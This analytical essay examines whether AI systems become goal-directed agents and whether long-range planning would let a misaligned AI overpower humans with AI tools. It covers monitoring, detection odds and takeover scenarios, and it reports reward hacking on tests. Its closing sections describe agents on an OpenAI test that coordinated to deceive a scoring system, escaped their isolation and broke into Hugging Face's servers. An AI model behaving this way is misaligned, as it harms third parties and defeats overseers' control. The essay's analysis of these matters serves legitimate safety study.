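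### Persistence as a kind of wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that a system with this skill already wants things, in the behavioural sense that it brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might change their minds if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

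Soares argues that long projects keep running into surprises, and that a system that drifted towards a new target after each one would seldom finish anything. He therefore expects wanting to increase with ability at long tasks. He also argues that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans acquired desires for things like good food and friends who admire them, and they went on to invent contraception. If developers discover that a very capable system has the wrong target and try to shut it down, the system will treat the shutdown as another obstacle to get around.

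Soares more or less admits that the link between long tasks and wanting is nearly a matter of definition. The danger comes from his claim about wrong targets, for which he says he offers even less argument. A target can also include limits. A plumber may try five ways to stop a leak and still leave when the customer tells him to, and trainers can reward a system for stopping on request as well as for persisting. Soares would probably answer that trainers choose the rewards but not the target that results. The danger then depends largely on whether a system learns to respect a stop order as thoroughly as it learns to overcome other interruptions, which Soares's argument doesn't establish either way.

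*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the book's website, similarly argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants this. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Although neither Anthropic nor users had asked it to, the model sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code, and users reported that it hid what it had done.

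Cheating on a test is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody requested. It is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, because we would also expect cheating from a system with no goal beyond its current task.

### Whether short training can produce long-term goals

Barak and Edelman define a goal much as Soares does. An agent has goal *X* if, in hindsight, the simplest explanation of its actions is that it was trying to achieve *X*. They disagree with him about how far ahead such goals will reach. They count winning a chess game, writing software to a specification and driving a car as short-term goals, and a ten-year company strategy and taking over the world as long-term ones.

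Barak and Edelman expect powerful systems to come from training on short-term objectives. They argue that a long-term goal would emerge consistently from such training only if it were causally related to the short-term objective, or at least correlated with it. Their example is an AI programmer that is rewarded for each program that passes its tests. Suppose that, once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get easy high scores later. Barak and Edelman think this worry is unfounded, because the training maximised the reward on each task separately and never rewarded sacrificing one task for another.

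They point out that GPT-3's training had already presented a similar opportunity. It scored how well the model predicted each word. A model that wrote "blah" over and over would do badly on the first few words, but after about ten repetitions the next "blah" would be very easy to predict. A system that aimed to maximize its total score might accept the early losses, but GPT-3 did not.

This is a good reason to doubt that training creates ambitions far beyond anything it rewards. But since GPT-3, training objectives have come to cover longer stretches of work. A trainer who rewards a system only when a whole software project works also rewards sacrifices within the project, such as spending an hour on tools that save three hours later. The horizon then extends to the end of the task, which may be hours away.

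A model could also carry habits from short training tasks into longer use. It might learn from thousands of four-hour tasks, for example, that getting access to more computers usually helps. If somebody then runs it for a month, it may keep getting access to more computers than any four-hour task would have needed. Nobody rewarded a month-long plan, but access was correlated with reward throughout training, which is enough to meet Barak and Edelman's condition. They concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals, but add that preventing this seems easier than aligning an AI that developers deliberately built to care about the long term. That is plausible, but it helps only if developers are willing to keep the episodes short.

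### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, most of them in software, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Because the horizon measures human time and not the model's running time, a model with a five-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person five hours.

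In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, from 2023, at about 3.5 minutes (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data to give a figure of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR's highest figure is 16 hours or more, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer.

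Cheating makes time-horizon figures harder to interpret. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to exploit faults in the tests or use forbidden methods. METR detected such attempts more often in this model than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In 2022 Barak and Edelman expected that developers could limit this kind of over-optimisation with standard techniques, but in 2026 it was still common enough to make a measurement unreliable.

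METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. The models also designed evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful. This matches the training arithmetic, since reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the result quickly.

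Everyday work seems harder than the tests. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR had measured time horizons several times longer in the spring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data like these that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate AI's ability to do real research tasks. Real jobs are messier than tasks a computer can grade. Still, success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so his criticism applies better to estimates of what AI can do now than to the claim that it is improving.

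These figures don't measure whether a model has goals of its own. A model that completes a 16-hour task must have kept to the task's goal, which supports the first part of Soares's argument, but it may have no aim left once it finishes. A model with a short horizon could have a lasting aim and be bad at achieving it. METR says it did not try to assess the model's alignment in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. To learn about lasting goals, researchers would have to look at other evidence, such as what a model does after a task ends or when somebody cancels the task halfway.

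### When the best plan is to promote the planner

A tool could also become an agent through its own advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources its owner has. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and may be the most useful of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step may not be explicit in the plan. The tool might become an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or the plan might ensure that the owner always consults the tool and does what it recommends.

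A commenter objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool instructed to do some limited thing and stop would disobey that instruction by creating an agent. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. Another reader thought that future tools would probably grow out of earlier tools that had not done this, and that Armstrong should first define when a tool becomes an agent.

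Armstrong's title is misleading, since his argument doesn't require the tool to want anything. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot for the cheapest way to answer customers' emails, it may well advise her to let it answer them, and that may even be good advice. When the plan is this plain, she can refuse it, or agree and read a sample of the replies. The danger is greater when step 40 of a plan she can't follow gives the chatbot the extra power, which is again Armstrong's problem with summaries.

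The argument also applies only to a planner that counts itself among the available resources. Google Maps doesn't, and engineers could prevent a more general tool from proposing plans that use the tool itself. But they would have to recognise plans that use it indirectly, and the owner would sometimes get a worse plan.

### Why buyers prefer finished work

One of Armstrong's readers asked how to keep humans from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. Most of the steps so far have probably happened this way. *Aren't AIs just tools?* lists announcements from 2025 in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promoted agents, and says they did so because users want agents and investors are excited about them.

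In late 2026, OpenAI marketed its new Astra model as designed for projects such as building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A person receives the finished workbook or memo and still decides whether to invest. These are short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's terms, and demand for them is not yet demand for machines that run companies. But making a workbook requires a long series of actions, so developers who want to sell a model that can do this have to train it for persistence.

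OpenAI's researchers seem to value agents highly. According to OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026. The company also asked, in two separate survey questions, how much of their team's computing or staff they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing and 40% of the staff. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents build the product.

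A made-up example shows when a buyer would choose an agent. Suppose a tool costs $5 per job and takes an hour of an employee's time at $40, while an agent costs $30 and takes no employee time. The agent saves $15 per job, so a sensible buyer would choose it. But if the agent fails on one more job in ten than the tool does, and each failure costs $200, those failures add an average of $20 per job. The agent then costs $50 per job and the tool $45, so the buyer would choose the tool.

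So buyers have their own reason to keep people in charge where mistakes are expensive, but they count only the losses they pay for. If $150 of each $200 loss falls on somebody else, the agent costs the buyer $35 per job, and she will choose it even though the tool would cost less once everyone's losses are counted. The harm from a misaligned agent could fall almost entirely on other people, so the market can't be relied on to keep such systems as tools.

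## Whether long-range planning gives an AI system an edge over humans with AI tools

If market forces don't keep AI systems as tools, somebody will probably build agents that make their own long-range plans, and some of those agents may be misaligned. How dangerous they are depends partly on whether the people opposing them also have AI tools. A chess engine beats any unaided grandmaster, but a grandmaster with the same engine is a much harder opponent. Barak and Edelman built their 2022 essay around this point. They expected AI to surpass humans in many fields, including hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but doubted that it would be much better at planning years ahead than people with AI tools.

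### Two hypotheses about losing control

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. They think a conflict between humanity and a misaligned system would look like this competition, because people would use every tool they have.

Their category of short-term AI includes systems that act as well as tools, as long as somebody can judge each piece of work on its own merits. Long-term goals require planning over a long time and around many other people or systems.

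They argue that humanity will lose control only if two hypotheses are true:

1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, *only* AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

They consider the second necessary because a misaligned system has to be stronger than the people of its own time, who will have excellent short-term AI. If short-term systems can design drugs and find security holes as well as long-term planners can, a country can use them and give up very little.

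However, the word "only" seems too strong, because a misaligned agent could win with a modest advantage if people were slow to use their tools or used them badly. The second hypothesis is closer to what such an agent would need to win reliably.

Barak and Edelman also suggest that the second hypothesis could fail even if long-term systems were the best at first, because engineers might extract the useful parts of such a system and leave its goals behind. In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Edelman, who posts as benedelman, agreed with a critic that this would probably be extremely hard. A more modest version is to have the long-term system explain what it has found, since ideas can be easier to learn than to discover, as with quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover but can be learned by undergraduates.

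### An AI adviser and an AI chief executive

To show what long-term planning would have to add, Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company could use AI. In one, an AI *adviser* simulates the effects of decisions and may suggest some, but people make the decisions. The adviser has to justify each suggestion by some measure they understand. For example, it might justify selling a product at a loss by the market share the company would gain.

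An AI *chief executive* chooses an entire strategy. The individual steps may not bring any measurable progress, and there may be no short explanation of why the strategy is good. Similarly, when a chess engine sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, the full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. The company's owners would have to follow the strategy without understanding it, and they would benefit only if they kept following it.

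Barak and Edelman find the adviser plausible but see little or no evidence for the chief executive. They think the real world is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches, and that a sensible board would not trust a system it couldn't evaluate.

Boards would have good reason to be cautious about an AI chief executive, because it would be hard to learn whether it was any good. A chess engine can play thousands of games in a day, but a ten-year strategy produces one result per decade. However, a misaligned agent carrying out its own plan doesn't need anyone to trust its strategy, as long as people don't stop it. The board's caution would limit the power people give such a system, but it wouldn't make the system's plans any worse.

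A reader of the essay also questioned whether engineers and scientists have short-term goals while leaders have long-term ones. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, well before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A system that is good at science may therefore need some skill at long-term planning, at least within a single subject.

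### What Swedish army tests reveal about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the average scores of Swedish men on an army test of cognitive ability, which uses a scale from 1 to 9.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
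| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Doctors and lawyers score higher on cognitive tests than the people who run companies and towns, although heads of large companies earn about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that companies, which already pay chief executives a great deal, would presumably hire cleverer ones if that made much difference.

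The scores come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, who were studying whether democracies attract able politicians. The data are unusually complete because the army tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980. Nearly all of them took the tests at 18 or 19, before university could have affected their scores. The data show that men can reach the top of business and politics without exceptional test scores.

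But the test can't identify the top 0.1%, because everyone in the top 4% gets the highest score, 9. Average scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 at small companies to 6.7 at large ones. Dal Bó and colleagues found the same pattern in politics, where scores increased from unsuccessful candidates to council members, mayors and members of parliament. This pattern is some evidence that cognitive ability helps with long-range decisions, although it might only mean that clever people are better at getting promoted.

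Leaders also need other qualities. Psychologists interviewed the men who scored at least 5 and rated their leadership potential, which included social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors and chief executives rated well, while academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest ratings. Medicine selects people through years of exams. An occupation's average score therefore depends on how people get into it as well as on what the work requires.

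Even perfect data on humans wouldn't settle whether long-range planning gives an AI system an edge over humans with AI tools, because the system's planning might be far outside the human range. Suppose a study of bicycle couriers found that the strongest riders delivered hardly any more parcels than the others, because everyone spent most of the day at traffic lights. The study would be good evidence that stronger legs add little, but it wouldn't tell us how many parcels a courier with a helicopter could deliver.

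Edelman accepted that the argument about chief executives might be the weakest in the essay, and said that the lack of good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning was a major source of his uncertainty. He also argued, more convincingly, that even if a cleverer chief executive would do better, advanced short-term AI might give an ordinary one the same benefit.

### Why better measurements buy little foresight

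Barak and Edelman expect "diminishing returns" from intelligence as plans get longer, because the future gets harder to predict. They point out that elaborate weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but that this advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Eventually even the best model does no better than a simple rule, such as assuming average weather for the time of year. They expect the same of economies and politics.

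They make this argument in words, but a standard formula for chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially, gives it a more exact form. Let δ be the initial error, Δ the largest error one can tolerate, and λ the rate at which errors grow. After time *t* the error is δe^(λ*t*). Setting this equal to Δ and solving for the time gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

*T* is how far ahead one can usefully predict. Suppose a forecaster measures the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees, and the error doubles every two days. The error reaches that limit after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days.

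Because of the logarithm, improving the measurements has surprisingly little effect:

| Improvement in measurement | Extra doubling times | Extra days in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 40 |

Making measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast from ten days to thirty. Forecasting a year ahead would require more precision than any instrument could achieve. If business and politics behave like this, even an extremely intelligent system will not know what a rival company will do in eight years.

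The formula assumes that the forecaster already has the right model of the system and lacks only exact measurements, so it leaves out other ways that intelligence can improve a forecast. A more intelligent forecaster may find a better model, or notice that some important quantity isn't chaotic. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and anybody can predict roughly how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years by counting its 20-year-olds. Barak and Edelman say that they don't mean "chaotic" in the full technical sense.

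A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on predictions. A town that can't forecast floods can build a dam, and an agent that can't foresee the next decade may still expect money and computing power to be useful in most cases. Long-term success doesn't always require long-range foresight. If a trading program earns 0.1% a day and reinvests its profits, it will have about 12 times its original money after ten years of 250 trading days each, without forecasting more than a day ahead.

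Forecasting tournaments could test the claim about diminishing returns, but only if they group questions by how far away the predicted events are. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI system's lead over skilled people with AI tools should be largest for events a few weeks or months away and shrink for events several years away. An average over all the questions could hide this difference. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, advises forecasters to concentrate on questions of middling difficulty, because effort helps little with very easy or nearly impossible ones.

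Business simulations, in which an AI system runs an imaginary company for months of simulated time, test whether the system keeps to a plan and remembers its commitments. But simulated customers and competitors are usually much simpler than real ones, and developers can run the same year again and again. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that the system could plan around real people.

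### How quick corrections can replace foresight

An agent that can correct its course often has less need to predict. Suppose a team is steering a balloon, and any error in its predicted position doubles every day. Each time the team measures the position to within one kilometre, it can put the balloon back on course. The largest error depends on how long it waits between corrections:

| Time between corrections | Largest error |
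|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.03 km |
| 1 day | 2 km |
| 3 days | 8 km |
| 7 days | 128 km |
| 10 days | 1,024 km |

A team with instruments a thousand times better, accurate to one metre, would be off by about 1.02 kilometres after ten days. In this example, correcting the course every hour with ordinary instruments works about as well as correcting it every ten days with the better ones, so speed can fully substitute for foresight.

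In the two-firms comparison, the human chief executive may have an equally good adviser, but if she takes a week to approve each change and the AI firm takes an hour, the AI firm will be much closer to its target. Its advantage would come from speed rather than planning, so Barak and Edelman could be wrong about which firm wins even if they are right about planning.

The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the situation changes. If errors doubled every year instead of every day, they would grow by only about 6% between a board's monthly meetings, and correcting them hourly would be hardly any better. Building a power station or winning over voters is probably closer to this slow case, whereas a cyberattack can be over before the board meets. A misaligned agent therefore has a reason to choose fast contests, because people with tools have their best chance in slow ones.

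Corrections also have to be possible. The balloon team can always get back on course, but an agent that has revealed its plans may not get a second attempt, because people may shut it down and search for copies. A takeover might involve a few steps that nobody can undo, and the agent would still need to predict how people would react to those steps.

### When both sides have the same tools

Barak and Edelman say in a parenthesis that long-term AI systems, like humans, may have the help of short-term AI. This deserves more attention than they give it. If a firm run by humans and a firm run by an AI can both use the same excellent coding system, neither gets an advantage from it. Any advantage then comes from differences between the decision-makers, including how fast they decide and how well they coordinate.

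The agent may even get more out of the tools than people do, because it can read their output as fast as they produce it, while people have to check the parts that matter. But people can keep some tools to themselves. A government could give its security services a system for finding software faults without offering it to the public. This helps only as long as the agent can't steal the system or get somebody to use it on its behalf.

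A related argument concerns a "planning overhang", a stock of planning capability that has built up and becomes available to a new AI agent all at once. If planning tools arrive before capable agents do, a new agent can use them to plan well from the day it first pursues a goal. This would undermine what people once expected, which was that early agents would be bad at planning, so their first attempts to get power would fail in obvious ways and serve as warnings.

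According to this argument, tools can help a future agent more than they help humans. Suppose people plan at level 50 on some scale, and a weak agent plans at level 20. A new tool that plans at level 50 gives people almost nothing, but it raises the agent from 20 to 50. If developers later improve the tool to level 60, both sides gain 10 levels, which brings the total gain to 40 for the agent and 10 for people. Even work that makes a tool more reliable could therefore help a misaligned agent, unless the same work also helped people to understand or control the agent.

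One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and planning tools later, so that the first agents are weak. This would be risky, since it gives up the tools' benefits and brings forward the systems people worry about. The argument also assumes a long period with good tools and no agents to use them. Developers have been using scaffolds to turn language models into agents for years, so weak agents have had time to fail in public. The overhang is still a concern if a planning tool suddenly gets much better, because every agent with access to it would improve at the same time.

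### One way in, and many chances to get caught

Another reader of the 2022 essay objected that an AI system has to find only one brilliant long-range strategy, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists. Defenders of computer systems have a similar problem. If a network has 100 ways in, and each has an independent 99% chance of being secure, the chance that all of them are secure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising each to 99.9% improves the chance to about 90%, but defenders have to do this for every entrance, including the ones they have forgotten about.

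Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detection is more important than prevention. Someone who wants an AI's help to cause harm has to succeed only once if the AI's refusal is the only defence, but has to escape notice every time if somebody is watching for suspicious requests. The same applies to a misaligned agent with a long plan. If a plan has 50 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of being noticed, the agent gets through them all unnoticed only about 8% of the time. Long plans are therefore riskier than short ones for the agent too. The calculation fails if an early step disables the monitoring, or if nobody acts on a warning in time.

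Defenders also start with nearly all the world's factories, money and computers, and they can make laws, freeze bank accounts and cut off a data centre's electricity. An agent would have to acquire such things without arousing suspicion. Edelman argued that coordination and deterrence, which people already use against each other, could also hold back a misaligned AI, provided that it isn't much more capable than its human-run opponents. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that condition would hold.

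Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that if intelligence depends on computing power, well-intentioned people can shift many contests in their own favour, as long as they have far more computing power than attackers and use it wisely.

#### Verified software

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman suggested that people with short-term AI could greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. The proof covers every input, so an attacker can't get in by finding an unusual one that the testers missed. This would remove much of the attacker's advantage of needing only one way in. But the specification may leave something out, and a proof about a bank's software doesn't stop an employee from giving away her password.

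By 2026 Barak had a broader case for expecting AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* explains that companies earn money from new features and often don't bear the cost of security faults. TeX, Donald Knuth's typesetting program, is nearly free of bugs partly because Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies won't have to choose between features and fixes. A hospital that can't afford security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch its network day and night.

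These are good reasons to expect better security eventually. But Barak concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner. If they do, a hospital would remain vulnerable until it improved its own security. He is less sure about biological weapons, where defenders need vaccines and protective equipment, which take longer to produce than a software update.

#### Whether the defenders' tools would change sides

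All of this assumes that the defenders' own AI works for them. One critic of the 2022 essay suggested the systems people use for defence might join the attack. Edelman asked whether this meant those systems would have long-term goals of their own that led them to cooperate. Without such goals, it is hard to see why a program that checks code for faults would join an attack.

Barak (2026) thinks the AI models of the time have "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat on its task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated aim. If so, two models with different instructions won't conspire, and people can use one to monitor the other. If each monitor misses 20% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, three together would miss only 0.8%. But if they all pursued the same hidden aim, they would miss everything, however many there were.

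In an intermediate case, the monitors may have no hidden aims but still make the same mistakes because they come from similar models, so three monitors may all miss the same trick and be no better than one. Barak published the essay in July 2026, shortly before news came out that a large group of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face.

### Persuasion and the dog with a bone

Bostrom listed "social manipulation" among the powers that a superintelligent system might have. Barak and Edelman were sceptical, remarking that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. Their claim has since had a fairly direct test.

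Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a typical 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still changed people's views more:

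| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| The coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed and message length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won in this experiment because it could give people more information in the same time, rather than by finding a deep weakness in human psychology. With no limits on its speed or message length, the AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.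 Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which helps a persuader that is willing to lie.

The advantage extended to behaviour. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to AI by about 21 pence.

These results count against the remark about the dog. An intelligent adult who can read arguments is easier to influence than a dog, and AI persuaded people better than the best human persuaders the researchers could find. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A system trying to control public opinion would therefore have to keep talking to people, though it would need only the immediate effect to get an engineer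 to approve one request that afternoon.

The experiments don't test Barak and Edelman's main comparison, because the people being persuaded had no AI to help them. Someone who could ask another system to check each claim might be much harder to convince. The AI was also doing a short task the researchers had set, so humans can use the same skill for their own purposes. The results show that AI can be very good at short-term social manipulation, but they provide little evidence about whether it can manipulate many people over several years as part of one plan.

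### How Barak's views have changed

Barak now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard. He has become more impressed by AI's abilities since 2022. In January 2025 he expected AI to reach human level in technical ability within two to four years, though he still argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. In March 2026 he wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes.

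Barak's essay of July 2026 discusses an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The summary of the model's reasoning was 125 pages long. Barak says this is clearly a model that can "conceive and execute long-term plans". The 2022 essay used almost the same words when it said that such a system might be possible, but that planning would not be AI's main advantage.

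This isn't quite a reversal, because in 2022 a scientific paper counted as short-term work on the grounds that people could judge it on its own merits, and a disproof would count as short-term for the same reason. A mathematical problem also stays the same while the model works on it, whereas competitors and voters react. The result is good evidence that a model can organise a long piece of reasoning, which makes the first hypothesis more plausible. It is much weaker evidence that the model could plan better than a well-advised government.

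Barak's view of what would limit a superior planner has also changed, less noticeably but perhaps more importantly. In 2022 he and Edelman relied mainly on the unpredictability of the world. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he says that a player with a large advantage in intelligence could predict an opponent's strategy and use strategies the opponent doesn't know about. This is much closer to the "three-dimensional chess" that the earlier essay dismissed. His hope now seems to depend more on defenders having greater computing power, and on AI monitors that don't conspire with the systems they watch.

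He also takes seriously a gradual loss of control, which he finds more realistic than a sudden escape by a single system and says nobody can fully rule out yet. In the version he considers, each generation of AI helps build and align the next, and each is a little less trustworthy than the one before. He expects misalignment to grow or shrink during this process rather than stay exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with enough investment, without needing a new discovery, but says this remains to be seen.

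## What each capacity contributed when AI systems acted outside their instructions

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left much better evidence about misaligned behaviour than any thought experiment. Investigators could read the agents' messages to each other and much of their private reasoning. Later that month, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tried to deceive real people. Outside evaluators saw GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, do something similar in a simulation.

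For each case, we can ask how much of the outcome came from speed, new ideas and persistence towards a goal. The number of copies is a separate factor because more copies can achieve more without any of them thinking faster, as in Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

### How a test became a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular fault. An agent proves success by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual cybersecurity filters and intended to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was not a target in the test.

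METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts.

- **8 July:** An agent with an impossible task used a shared internal service to leave a note asking for help. Others found it and replied, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.
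- **9 July:** The agents confirmed a way to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they began looking for ways to deceive it.
- **10 July:** One agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed on the internet.
- **11 July:** Agents extracted private data from Hugging Face's servers in the morning and were running their own commands there by the afternoon.
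- **12 July:** Many agents, including all the main organisers of the attack, stopped at about the same time. METR doesn't know why.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out the rest.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that they also copied four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### What the agents were after

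The reports on Hugging Face mostly support the explanation that the AI was taking an unintended route to an assigned task, rather than pursuing some other goal. A pupil who breaks into the staff room to read tomorrow's exam questions is also taking an unintended route, but if he keeps breaking in after the exam, he probably has some other goal.

METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The classifiers found that 97 agents expressed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. They also found that about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scoring system, while about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or earlier attempts. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. On either account, the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's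 report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' behaviour fits this too. OpenAI's evaluations included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. After the incident, OpenAI tested a model on ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the company's public products, and found that this could make break-ins to infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. If the model had a strong goal that didn't depend on its instructions, the rate would probably not have fallen so much, unless the model was hiding that goal.

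But some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Some described this as altruistic. Helping the group had become a goal that nobody assigned, and it sometimes outweighed the assigned one. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to unofficial channels. There is little sign that the goal would have outlasted the tests, though METR's investigation didn't cover how the agents would behave in other circumstances.

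METR's findings on motive also have an unusual weakness. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### What each capacity added at Hugging Face

Persistence seems to have contributed the most to turning cheating into a break-in. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. They spent days trying to defeat a check they were worried about, but OpenAI had never installed it, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Less persistent agents might have done so, or given up, without harming anyone.

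About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale. These percentages alone don't show that persistence was decisive, since OpenAI may have started many more agents with the research model. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's finding that agents were generally more likely to use the message board when they were allowed more reasoning.

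The number of copies helped partly because one agent's discovery was immediately available to hundreds of others. One agent found both the login details and the first way to extract private data from the servers. After others confirmed that this method worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

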